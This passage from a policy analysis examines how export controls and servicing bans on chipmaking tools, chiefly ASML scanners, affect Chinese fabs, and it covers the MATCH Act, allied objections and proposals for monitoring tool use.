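BIS put Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed DRAM start-up, on the Entity List in October 2018. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from its new fab, and UMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker developing Jinhua's manufacturing process, suspended its work. The fab had not yet reached volume production, and the launch stalled.

Jinhua is the clearest case of a fab failing after it lost support, but it lost more than servicing. It no longer had a partner to supply its process, and it faced US criminal charges over trade secrets from the American memory maker Micron, though a US judge acquitted it in 2024. A new fab also needs far more help than an established one, because engineers are still installing the tools and adjusting them to work together. The setback was not permanent, since by late 2024 the trade press counted Jinhua among the Chinese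 sellers of cheap DRAM.

#### YMTC

KLA and Lam Research withdrew their engineers from YMTC's plant in October 2022, and when YMTC was added to the Entity List that December, its access to American tools and parts was also restricted. YMTC was better prepared than Jinhua. Nikkei Asia reported that it had begun a campaign in 2019 to remove American suppliers, with more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers working on it full time. CSIS notes that no significant US controls applied to YMTC when the campaign began.

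CSIS judged in its study that earlier controls had "meaningfully reversed progress" in Chinese NAND manufacturing, but it wasn't sure the setback would last. YMTC now seems to have recovered, at least technically. *China's draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix's reported patent licensing* (Downing, 2026) describes reported deals in which the two South Korean companies license YMTC's patents for bonding wafers together, a way of building NAND chips. Competitors would probably pay for those patents only if the technology were useful. However, the deals are better evidence of the quality of YMTC's designs than of how well its American machines run.

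Other events make it hard to isolate the effect of lost servicing. A worldwide slump in memory prices led NAND makers to cut production in 2023, so YMTC might have slowed anyway. Its later recovery could owe as much to state money, stockpiled parts, and Japanese and Chinese tools as to successful repairs.

#### SMIC

The House Select Committee on the CCP found that BIS kept approving exports of chipmaking equipment to SMIC, under a permissive licensing policy, after the company was added to the Entity List in December 2020. SMIC's growth in 2021 therefore shows very little about what happens to tools without support.

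SMIC's loss of American support at its advanced fabs became more serious in October 2022, when American engineers and suppliers needed licences to continue working with them. SMIC still introduced its N+3 process and expanded its advanced production. Without SMIC's internal records, outsiders cannot tell how much higher output or yield would have been with American help.

SMIC also kept its most important foreign service provider, ASML. As of April 2026, the Dutch government, unlike the American one, still allowed servicing in China (van Gerven, 2026, *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*). SMIC's record suggests that a large fab can manage without American engineers for its etching, deposition and inspection tools, but it doesn't show that the fab could manage without ASML.

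### How fabs replace the maker's service

A fab's simplest precaution is to buy spare parts early. CSIS reports that a Lam Research executive described "inventory stocking" by Chinese customers in August 2024. Stocks are most useful for parts that wear out at a predictable rate, such as filters and seals. Rare failures are harder to prepare for, because the fab has to guess which of thousands of parts will break.

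A fab can take some rare parts from an idle machine. If the control electronics fail in one scanner, the fab can replace them with those from another of the same model. This works less well for laser chambers and other parts that wear out in every machine, because those in the idle scanner may be nearly as old. The fab also loses the use of a scanner that it bought for perhaps $80 million.

The fab also needs people who know the machines. Toolmakers' service teams have trained their customers' staff for years. CSIS reports that before October 2022 they could also help Chinese fabs plan facilities, install tools and solve production problems. Industry sources told CSIS that this help sometimes included developing advanced processes under contract. Most of that knowledge stayed in China when the engineers left. Chinese companies can also recruit the toolmakers' former employees, and a Dutch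 newspaper reported in 2023 that a former ASML employee accused of stealing secrets had gone to work for Huawei.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said at an event held by the news outlet Semafor in November that if ASML left its Chinese customers, someone else would immediately start servicing the machines under another brand. He added that this had already happened to other toolmakers' equipment, and that the fabs using it were still running normally (王, 2026, *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*).

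Fouquet has an obvious interest in arguing that a servicing ban would fail, and he didn't name the toolmakers. His account is plausible for etching and deposition machines but less convincing for scanners. TrendForce thinks third parties may struggle to replace the manufacturers' precision components, proprietary software and process settings on high-end equipment.

Chinese fabs have already used outsiders to upgrade older ASML scanners. But fitting an improved part while ASML still maintains the rest of the machine is much easier than keeping the whole machine accurate for five years without ASML.

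Chinese toolmakers could eventually supply more of the parts, or replacement scanners. Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* describes a 28 nm immersion scanner that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment announced in 2023, as well as the prototype from another Chinese firm that SMIC is testing. Forecasts differ a good deal:

- The bank UBS expects China to manufacture immersion scanners in volume within two to five years, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*.
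- @lithos_graphein thinks even 2030 is too early. The writer points out that Nikon builds immersion scanners as good as ASML's and still can't get them into advanced fabs.
- A supply-chain executive quoted in Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* calls local lithography tools "still a blank spot".

Nikon's difficulty may be a poor guide to what would happen after a cut-off, because its potential customers can buy from ASML instead. A Chinese fab without that option would accept a worse machine. Optics are a harder problem to solve. The House Select Committee notes that ASML could not operate without Zeiss's lenses and mirrors, and that Chinese toolmakers have nothing of the same quality.

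### How quickly output would fall

Predictions range from a shutdown within months to almost no effect. When a Dutch servicing ban seemed likely in 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that advanced scanners "may become inoperable next year". Fouquet said in November that the machines would not necessarily stop. TrendForce expects slower expansion, higher costs and larger stocks of spare parts in the short term, but no immediate halt to existing lines.

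A rough calculation shows why the range is so wide. The share of time a machine loses to faults is

stops per year × days per stop ÷ 365

Suppose a scanner has 12 unplanned stops a year, and that losing the manufacturer makes each repair slower but doesn't change how often faults occur:

| Time to repair each fault | Share of the year lost |
|---|---|
| Half a day, with ASML on site | 1.6% |
| 5 days, with local engineers and spare parts in stock | 16% |
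| 20 days, if the fab has to find or copy a part | 66% |

The same number of faults could therefore reduce output slightly or by two-thirds, depending mainly on whether the fab has the right parts. In the first year, the fab could draw on its stocks and stay near the middle row. It would move towards the bottom row as the stocks ran out, unless Chinese suppliers had learned to make the parts by then.

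A machine can also keep running but make worse chips. A scanner that nobody can calibrate properly may become useless for 7 nm chips while still making good 28 nm ones. If its overlay error grew from 2.5 to 4 nm, the error would take up four-fifths of the 5 nm margin for cutting lines at a 20 nm pitch. The margin is a quarter of the pitch, so at the 90 nm pitch of a 28 nm chip it is more than 22 nm, and a 4 nm error would do little harm.

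However, the fab can give its advanced lines the best machines, engineers and parts. Three or four scanners, about 1% of a fleet of 350, might be enough to meet Huawei's 2026 target. Even if half the scanners in China stopped, the rest could in principle make many times that number of chips, if enough of them stayed accurate.

Scanners that lose support therefore seem more likely to decline over a year or more than to stop suddenly. The effect on AI chip production would depend less on how many scanners still worked than on whether Chinese engineers could keep perhaps a dozen good ones calibrated. The cases of Jinhua, YMTC and SMIC provide no direct evidence on this, because no public account shows how a scanner performed after ASML stopped supporting it.

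### Chips for cars and appliances

A servicing ban on a particular model of machine affects every fab that owns one, whatever chips it makes. If ASML loses permission to maintain the NXT:1980i scanner in China, a fab that uses it to make AI chips loses support, but so does one that uses it to make chips that control car windows or washing machines. The American rules on technicians avoid much of this problem because they depend on what the fab makes, but enforcing them requires finding out what that is.

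Ending support may hurt production of older chips more than production of AI chips. Suppose a company has 20 scanners and uses two of them for AI chips. If one of those two breaks, the company can take a part from any of the other 18, so production of older chips falls first. The same could happen between companies if the Chinese government told one to give up parts for another. Ending support would then reduce AI chip production only after much of the capacity for older chips had been lost.

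Supporters of a ban can fairly call this capacity a danger, because any of the 18 scanners could switch to advanced chips later, but that is an argument for restricting Chinese chipmaking in general. Manufacturers outside China also buy the older chips and would have to find other suppliers.

### What the maker stops seeing

A cut-off would also end the service visits that give the manufacturer clues to how a fab uses its machines. Fouquet argues that ASML can accurately know the state of its machines only by maintaining them, and that it would lose "control" of them if it withdrew. Ending the visits would also weaken the American red flags, many of which depend on what a company notices while dealing with its customer.

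@lithos_graphein worries more about what China would gain, arguing that a ban would leave a Chinese toolmaker, Shanghai Aishengna, free to service the scanners and copy them part by part. The company would also get the machines' internal data, which ASML uses to improve its designs and which even the fabs can't see. In @lithos_graphein's view, that data would be worth more to a competitor than the hardware.

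This argument has some merit, because data from hundreds of working scanners would show how parts age and where errors come from. But it depends on a new service company being able to get data that ASML keeps from its customers, and the article doesn't show how easy that would be. ASML's presence also offers limited protection, because a company that owns a scanner can already take it apart if it is willing to sacrifice the machine.

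The information has not prevented misuse either. SMIC developed and expanded its 7 nm production while ASML could still service its scanners. ASML's engineers may have had a good idea of what the machines were doing, but the company had no general duty to report it to the US government, and the work was often legal. Losing the information would matter more if governments had been collecting it and acting on it.

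### The fabs that Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC own in China

Foreign companies also run large fabs in China with American tools. Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian, and TSMC makes logic chips in Nanjing at nodes down to 16 nm. The US government let such fabs keep operating after the October 2022 controls, and later made the permission more durable through the validated end-user programme. Under this programme, BIS approves a particular facility, and suppliers can then ship to it without applying each time. A maintenance team in Xi'an could therefore order a pump almost as easily as one in South Korea.

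In 2025 the Commerce Department revoked these standing authorisations, effective at the end of the year, calling them a "Biden-era loophole". AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that annual licences replaced them, allowing suppliers to ship certain equipment and technology in limited quantities. In August 2025 the department said it did not intend to license upgrades.

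Quantity limits are awkward for maintenance because nobody knows in advance how many parts will break. Suppose a fab expects ten pumps to fail in a year, and the failures are random and independent. If the licence covers exactly ten, the chance of needing more is about 42%. To be 95% sure of having enough, the fab has to ask for 15. An official may see that as a reasonable reserve or as the beginning of a stockpile. (The terms of the licences are not public, so it isn't clear how tightly they limit spare parts.)

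The line between maintaining a fab and improving it is also less firm than the department's statement suggests. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that both companies are raising spending on equipment at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027. Samsung confirmed to Reuters that it is modernising in close cooperation with Washington (Kommersant, *Reuters*, 2026). Some upgrades may use tools that need no American licence, or the US government may be more flexible in practice than its statement implies.

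The Commerce Department has been less flexible about adding capacity in Dalian. SK Hynix wants American tools to fill empty cleanroom space there, and its subsidiary Solidigm argued that the extra income would help pay for two NAND plants in New York State, at a cost of about $45 billion. AsiaOne reports that Solidigm's executives met department officials nearly ten times between late August and early November. Jeffrey Kessler, who is in charge of export controls, maintained that the tools should not go to China to upgrade or expand capacity, although the department had not formally refused the licence. The company was negotiating separately for a 2027 licence to keep the existing plant running.

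Solidigm has since dropped the New York plan after the delays over Dalian, according to a Reuters report of 4 December cited by 권 (2026), in *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민[종합]*. The same article, published on 9 December, reports that the US government had not yet issued the 2027 licences for Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese fabs.

Annual licences let the US government ask each year what a fab is making and change the terms. They also prevent the fab from planning its maintenance more than a year ahead, so its owner has good reason to stockpile parts and find suppliers outside American control, as YMTC did before it lost support.

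## Proposals for countrywide bans, servicing bans and monitoring

Under the main proposals for fixing end-use rules, a tool's export would no longer depend on what a Chinese fab does with it. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would keep immersion scanners out of nearly all Chinese fabs and require licences to service many of those already there. Fedasiuk and Torres recommend something similar. A government could enforce such a ban much more easily than section 744.23, but the ban would also stop a lot of legitimate business, and it needs the help of the Dutch government, which objects to it. A milder proposal is to keep selling the tools and monitor them, which would depend on the fab's cooperation.

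### What the MATCH Act would bar

The first version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), dated 2 April, would ban the supply of certain tools to anywhere in China and of nearly all goods to certain fabs.

The countrywide ban would cover every immersion DUV scanner, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". Whether a Chinese fab could buy a machine would no longer depend on a 0.2 nm difference in overlay. The ban would also cover cobalt deposition machines, tools for making through-silicon vias, and cryogenic etching machines, which chill the wafer to cut deep, narrow holes. Tools in entries 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993 would be covered unless officials decided otherwise. Officials would add any other tool or component that no "country of concern" makes in high volume and to the standard of the market leader.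 Exporters would need a licence, which officials would refuse as a matter of policy. Existing foreign-owned fabs, such as Samsung's in Xi'an, would be exempt.

The ban on supplying particular fabs covers those in China that make advanced-node chips, with the same exemption. It also covers every fab of CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC, YMTC and their subsidiaries and affiliates, according to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* reports that the sponsors want to keep these companies from buying equipment for older fabs and later moving it to advanced ones. Naming the companies deals with that problem fairly well. For example, SMIC's wafer bridge would no longer matter, because the ban would cover the buildings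 at both ends.

The bill's rule on business partners is harder to apply. It covers the fabs of any company that has a joint venture, a research agreement or a similar arrangement with one of the named firms or with a Chinese toolmaker. A seller would no longer need to know which node a start-up runs, but it might need to know whether the start-up has a contract with Huawei, which could be just as secret. The rule also isn't limited to fabs in China, so read literally, it could cover a European chipmaker that does joint research with Huawei.

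US officials would first ask allied governments to adopt the same controls. After 150 days, they would have to certify that every allied country that makes these tools had done so, or apply US controls to exports from those that had not. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps". The US controls could cover any foreign item with a chip in it, much as the foreign direct product rules do now, but without the exemption for the Netherlands and Japan.

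### How the revised version differs

Representative Michael Baumgartner, the main House sponsor, softened the bill later in April with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). In June he offered a similar text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for the annual defence bill.

| | First version (2 April) | Revised version (June) |
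|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | All | Probably still all |
| Other tools on the minimum list | 3B001, 3B002, most of 3B993, and several types by name | 3B001 and 3B002 |
| Chipmakers covered by name | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong, with affiliates and partners | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, where US end-user or end-use controls already applied in January 2026 |
| Export applications | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
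| Servicing at covered fabs | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence |
| Time for allies to act | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |

The revised text includes immersion scanners indirectly. It lists the scanner paragraph of 3B993 but omits one parameter, almost certainly the overlay band. That leaves the resolution test, which all of ASML's immersion scanners meet.

Hua Hong's Fab 6 could not buy an immersion scanner under either version. But the revised version no longer names Hua Hong, so whether Fab 6 could buy an ordinary etching machine or a pump would depend on whether it was "engaged in the production" of advanced-node chips. Research on a 7 nm process might not count, and BIS declined to settle that question in 2023.

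The revised bill would require the government to identify the advanced fabs every year and report them to Congress, rather than leaving each seller to determine which fabs are advanced. This is close to what the Semiconductor Industry Association requested in 2023. However, officials could submit the list confidentially. Sellers would then have to wait for regulations or letters that named the fabs, or keep investigating customers themselves.

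The proposed change on servicing is also ambiguous. Officials would have to certify each year that the United States and its allies review servicing applications "under the same standard". That could mean the presumption of denial that applies to exports, or only that all of these countries treat servicing applications alike.

### The bill in early December

On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach three chip bills to the defence bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. This greatly improved the MATCH Act's chances, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. But on 8 December IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the act was too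 broad and might have to wait.

Later that day, a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which included the MATCH Act. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote within days. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told them that the act was softer than the original but would still require a ban on using US technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy. This fits the June text, though the details may have changed since.

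If the act became law on 31 December with the June deadlines, allies would have 240 days, until late August 2027, or 300 days, until late October, with the extension. Chinese fabs could use the time to stockpile immersion scanners. If they kept buying about 90 a year, as they probably did in 2024, they would get about 59 more by the August deadline, or 74 by the October one. The Dutch government could prevent much of this if it were willing to refuse export licences.

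The administration might not carry out the act at all. Sebastian Reyn, ASML's head of geopolitical affairs, told Dutch members of parliament on 9 December that this remained to be seen, according to Nieuws.nl's *ASML en de Match Act* (2026). ASML would welcome inaction, but Reyn's doubt is reasonable. The revised text leaves officials to judge whether allied controls have "the same practical effect" as American ones, and an administration that wanted to avoid a dispute could decide that they do.

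### What a countrywide ban would fix

Suppose a company had sold Fab 6 an immersion scanner in 2023 for 28 nm work. To penalise the company under section 744.23, BIS might have to show what the fab was making and what the company knew about it. Under a countrywide ban, BIS would only have to show that the scanner went to China without a licence, which shipping papers could prove, as they did against Applied Materials. BIS's visits would also become more useful, because an officer who found a new scanner in a Chinese fab would have found a violation.

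The ban would also make it pointless for a buyer to set up a new company, divide a site into separate buildings or make false statements about its plans in order to buy a scanner.

A ban on new sales would not affect the roughly 350 immersion scanners that China may already have, and three or four of those might be enough to meet Huawei's 2026 target. It would mainly limit China's ability to expand production in later years and replace worn-out machines. It would also stop fabs from buying scanners for 28 nm chips, the trade that BIS's calibrated controls were meant to protect.

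### Thresholds based on capability

Fedasiuk and Torres recommend three measures:

- Regulators would set thresholds for scanners based on measurable properties, such as aperture, overlay, wavelength and the use of immersion.
- BIS would presume that it will refuse a licence for advanced lithography machines going anywhere in China.
- Allied governments would stop companies from servicing machines in China that meet the same thresholds, whoever owns them.

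They argue that this would mean BIS no longer had to prove what a buyer or seller knew or intended. They also say that it would stop exports only of immersion scanners that a fab could use for advanced chips after refurbishment.

The first measure is only partly new, since the control list already uses resolution and overlay. Choosing the thresholds is difficult because ASML's current immersion models all have the same aperture, and even the NXT:1980i can pattern 7 nm chips. A threshold low enough to block that machine would leave Chinese fabs with few or no immersion scanners to buy, so its effect on scanners would be close to that of the MATCH Act.

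Allowing for refurbishment would mean restricting even less capable machines. If outside engineers could improve a machine's overlay by a hypothetical 0.5 nm, a government that wanted to keep machines with an overlay of 2.4 nm or better out of China would have to restrict those sold with an overlay of 2.9 nm or better. Nobody has published measurements showing how much improvement is realistic.

### Controls on components

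Fedasiuk and Torres recognise that China could buy restricted components through other countries and assemble the machines at home. They would eventually extend the thresholds to vital components but prioritise whole machines, because assembling a scanner from parts is much harder than buying one.

The revised MATCH Act would address components sooner. Within 90 days, officials would have to consider whether to restrict DUV light sources, optics, lasers, electrostatic chucks (which hold a wafer in place with electric charge) and some equipment that supplies radio-frequency power to the plasma in etching machines. The act would also treat every Chinese toolmaker as a covered facility, so the restrictions would apply to suppliers of the firms trying to build a Chinese scanner.

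The United States also has influence over ASML through components, because Cymer, in California, makes light sources for ASML's scanners. BIS could let Cymer supply ASML on the condition that no finished scanner goes to China without permission. This end-use control would be easier to enforce than most, because ASML ships a limited number of very large machines to known addresses.

A ban would be harder to enforce on small components with several uses. A power supply that fits an advanced etching machine may also fit an older one, so a broad ban would also restrict ordinary production. Enforcing a narrower ban would require knowing where each part ended up. Fabs also need many of the same components as spares, so a component ban would partly be a servicing ban.

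### What a servicing ban would change

The bill defines servicing broadly, to include remote diagnosis, software updates, training and passing on good maintenance practice. An ASML specialist who talked a Chinese technician through a repair by phone would therefore be servicing the machine.

This would close a gap in the current rules, which let a Dutch engineer from ASML replace a scanner's German water pump in a 7 nm fab without a US licence. Under the act, the United States could regulate the scanner because it contains chips. If the Netherlands had not adopted equivalent rules by the deadline, the same repair would need a US licence, even though the pump contains no chip.

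A Chinese contractor would also need a license to service the machines, but BIS would struggle to enforce that requirement. The rule would therefore mostly stop the manufacturer from servicing them and leave the work to someone beyond BIS's reach. How well the machines would then run is uncertain.

The Dutch government might have trouble meeting the deadline even if it agreed. Its existing law controls services mainly when they support weapons, so it might need new legislation to restrict ordinary repairs. It could instead refuse licences for parts and software, since the bill accepts other measures with the same practical effect. That would stop most serious repairs but not advice or adjustments.

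Fedasiuk and Torres would base the servicing ban on the machine rather than its owner, so that an unlisted fab could not keep a capable scanner running. Officials would not need to know what the fab makes, but a fab that makes chips for washing machines would also lose support if its scanner met the threshold. The revised MATCH Act might let such a fab keep its service contract, because it requires a licence without clearly telling officials to refuse it. However, officials deciding on the licence would probably ask what the fab makes.

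### The allies' objection

The Dutch government already restricts exports of immersion scanners, but it objects to the United States making that decision for it. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" because each country sets its own export rules. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with President Trump. Trade minister Sjoerdsma was due in Washington on 9 and 10 December to argue against it.

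The European Commission takes the same view. Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", as quoted in People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). (The outlet belongs to the Chinese state, but IO+ reports the same position.)

The sponsors reply that the bill begins with diplomacy, and that uniform controls serve the allies' "collective national security", in the words of Sen. Kim's office. US officials could lift the American controls for a country that adopted its own, but would have to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the country had materially weakened its controls, including through how it handled licences. Dutch officials could therefore decide individual cases, but not adopt a more lenient policy than the American one. Uniform controls would address the complaint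 that American companies face stricter rules than their competitors, but they wouldn't give the Dutch government the choice it wants.

The Dutch government's consent matters in practice. BIS has considerable power over ASML because the company uses American parts and has American subsidiaries, but the scanners leave from the Netherlands, where customs officers check exports and courts enforce the law. If the Dutch government thought the rule illegitimate, it would have little reason to look for violations.

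### Lost sales and Chinese replacements

Boero (2026), in *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act*, reports that ASML publicly opposes the bill and fears that its effects would spread through the whole chip industry. IO+ estimates that the bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, several times the commonly cited service revenue. That figure covers all of ASML's Chinese business, so it fits the first version of the bill better than the revised one, which would still let many older fabs buy dry scanners.

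American toolmakers have mixed interests. They would lose Chinese sales of any newly restricted tools, but they would no longer lose orders to Dutch and Japanese companies that face looser rules. In 2020, Applied Materials worried about losing SMIC's orders to foreign competitors. The revised bill forbids officials from extending the deadline in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones. It also no longer names cryogenic etching machines, some of which Lam Research probably makes.

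ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales would only make Chinese companies build their own tools faster. Representative Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, replied in an interview cited by IO+ that China will "inevitably" use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push ASML out of the market. Both expect China to replace ASML's tools with its own, but they disagree about whether a ban would speed that up.

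A ban would probably speed up China's development of its own tools, at least for scanners, because Chinese fabs that couldn't buy from ASML would have to accept worse machines and help improve them. But China was trying to replace foreign tools long before this bill, so continued sales would not remove the incentive. The argument for a ban is that until China can make its own scanners, its fabs would have to make AI chips with the ones they already have. That period may be short, since the act would expire after five years and UBS expects China to manufacture immersion scanners in volume within two to five years.

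### How China might retaliate

When congressional leaders moved to put the three chip measures into the defence bill in July, the Chinese government denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China could already respond under regulations its State Council issued on 7 April, which allow countermeasures against foreign laws if China considers their extraterritorial reach unlawful and harmful to its interests.

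IO+ reports that China could severely punish foreign companies that abandon contracts to obey another country's sanctions, under decrees it adopted this year. If ASML had promised to maintain a scanner until 2030 and a US rule then forbade the work, it would have to break either Chinese or US rules. China could also further restrict its exports of critical raw materials, which would hurt companies that have nothing to do with chipmaking tools.

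Fedasiuk and Torres accept that retaliation is likely and that ASML would lose revenue, but they consider unrestricted stockpiling far worse. That judgement depends on how much the ban would reduce China's output of AI chips, which they don't estimate.

### Selling the tools and watching their use

Monitoring would let fabs keep buying tools for older chips. Some forms of monitoring exist, but the MATCH Act would not require any device or log in a chipmaking tool. The revised text would only create a confidential channel for companies and the public to give information to officials.

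| Measure | Status in December 2026 | How a fab could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence conditions on use | In force for licensed items | Break them when no outsider is present |
| Yearly confirmation by the exporter | In force for some older tools, under License Exception RFF | Mislead the exporter |
| Duty on toolmakers to report suspected misuse | No general duty | Keep visiting engineers away from the evidence |
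| Tamper-resistant usage logs | An idea; scanners already record much of the data | Mislabel wafers or disconnect the log |
| Location checks | Congress is considering them for AI chips | Leave the tool in place and change its use |
| Remote disabling | Reported for some EUV machines; not required for DUV | Block the command or replace the controls |

A usage log would provide the most information. A scanner's software already handles the mask, light settings and alignment measurements for each job. If the machine signed these records with a secret key, the fab could not easily alter them later. An inspector could compare the number of exposures with the number of older chips the fab claimed to have made.

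The comparison would have to be very exact. Suppose inspectors accepted an unexplained difference of 1%, the tolerance BIS uses when it counts memory units returning from China. With 350 scanners, 4,000 exposures a day on each, and 50 exposures for every 7 nm wafer, that 1% would be enough for

0.01 × 350 × 4,000 × 365 ÷ 50 ≈ 102,000 wafers a year

or about what Huawei needs for its 2026 target. Fabs repeat failed exposures and run test wafers, so a difference of 1% would not look suspicious. Spreading advanced production so thinly over so many machines would be very inefficient, however, and the light settings might also give it away. A log would make cheating harder, but it could not rule it out.

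The fab also controls the information the machine receives. It could label a 7 nm wafer as a 28 nm one, or feed false readings to the sensors. It could also report a scanner as scrapped and keep using it without logging its use. Inspectors could seal the electronics and make surprise visits, but they would need China's permission to enter.

Location checks suit AI chips better than chipmaking tools. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the defence bill would require businesses to track their chips to combat smuggling. A restricted chip found anywhere in China is evidence of a violation, but a scanner in a Shanghai fab may be there under licence.

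Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could remotely disable its EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. A fab can block a command sent over a network by unplugging the cable. A more robust design would stop the machine unless the manufacturer supplied a new code every month, as some software already requires. Engineers with unlimited time and access might still get around this by replacing the control computer or altering its software, and the same method could then work on every scanner of that model.

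Someone would also have to decide when to withhold the code. To withhold it because a fab had started making advanced chips, the government would need the same evidence of use that it lacks now. Withholding it by mistake would stop a legitimate fab, at a cost of thousands of euros a minute. ASML would need access to the installed scanners to fit the new controls, and their owners would have strong reasons to refuse.

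Monitoring also conflicts with a servicing ban. It would require the manufacturer to keep supplying updates and checking the equipment, and a fab has a reason to allow this if it depends on the manufacturer for repairs. The MATCH Act's definition of servicing includes remote diagnosis and software updates, so ASML might need a licence to run the monitoring system.
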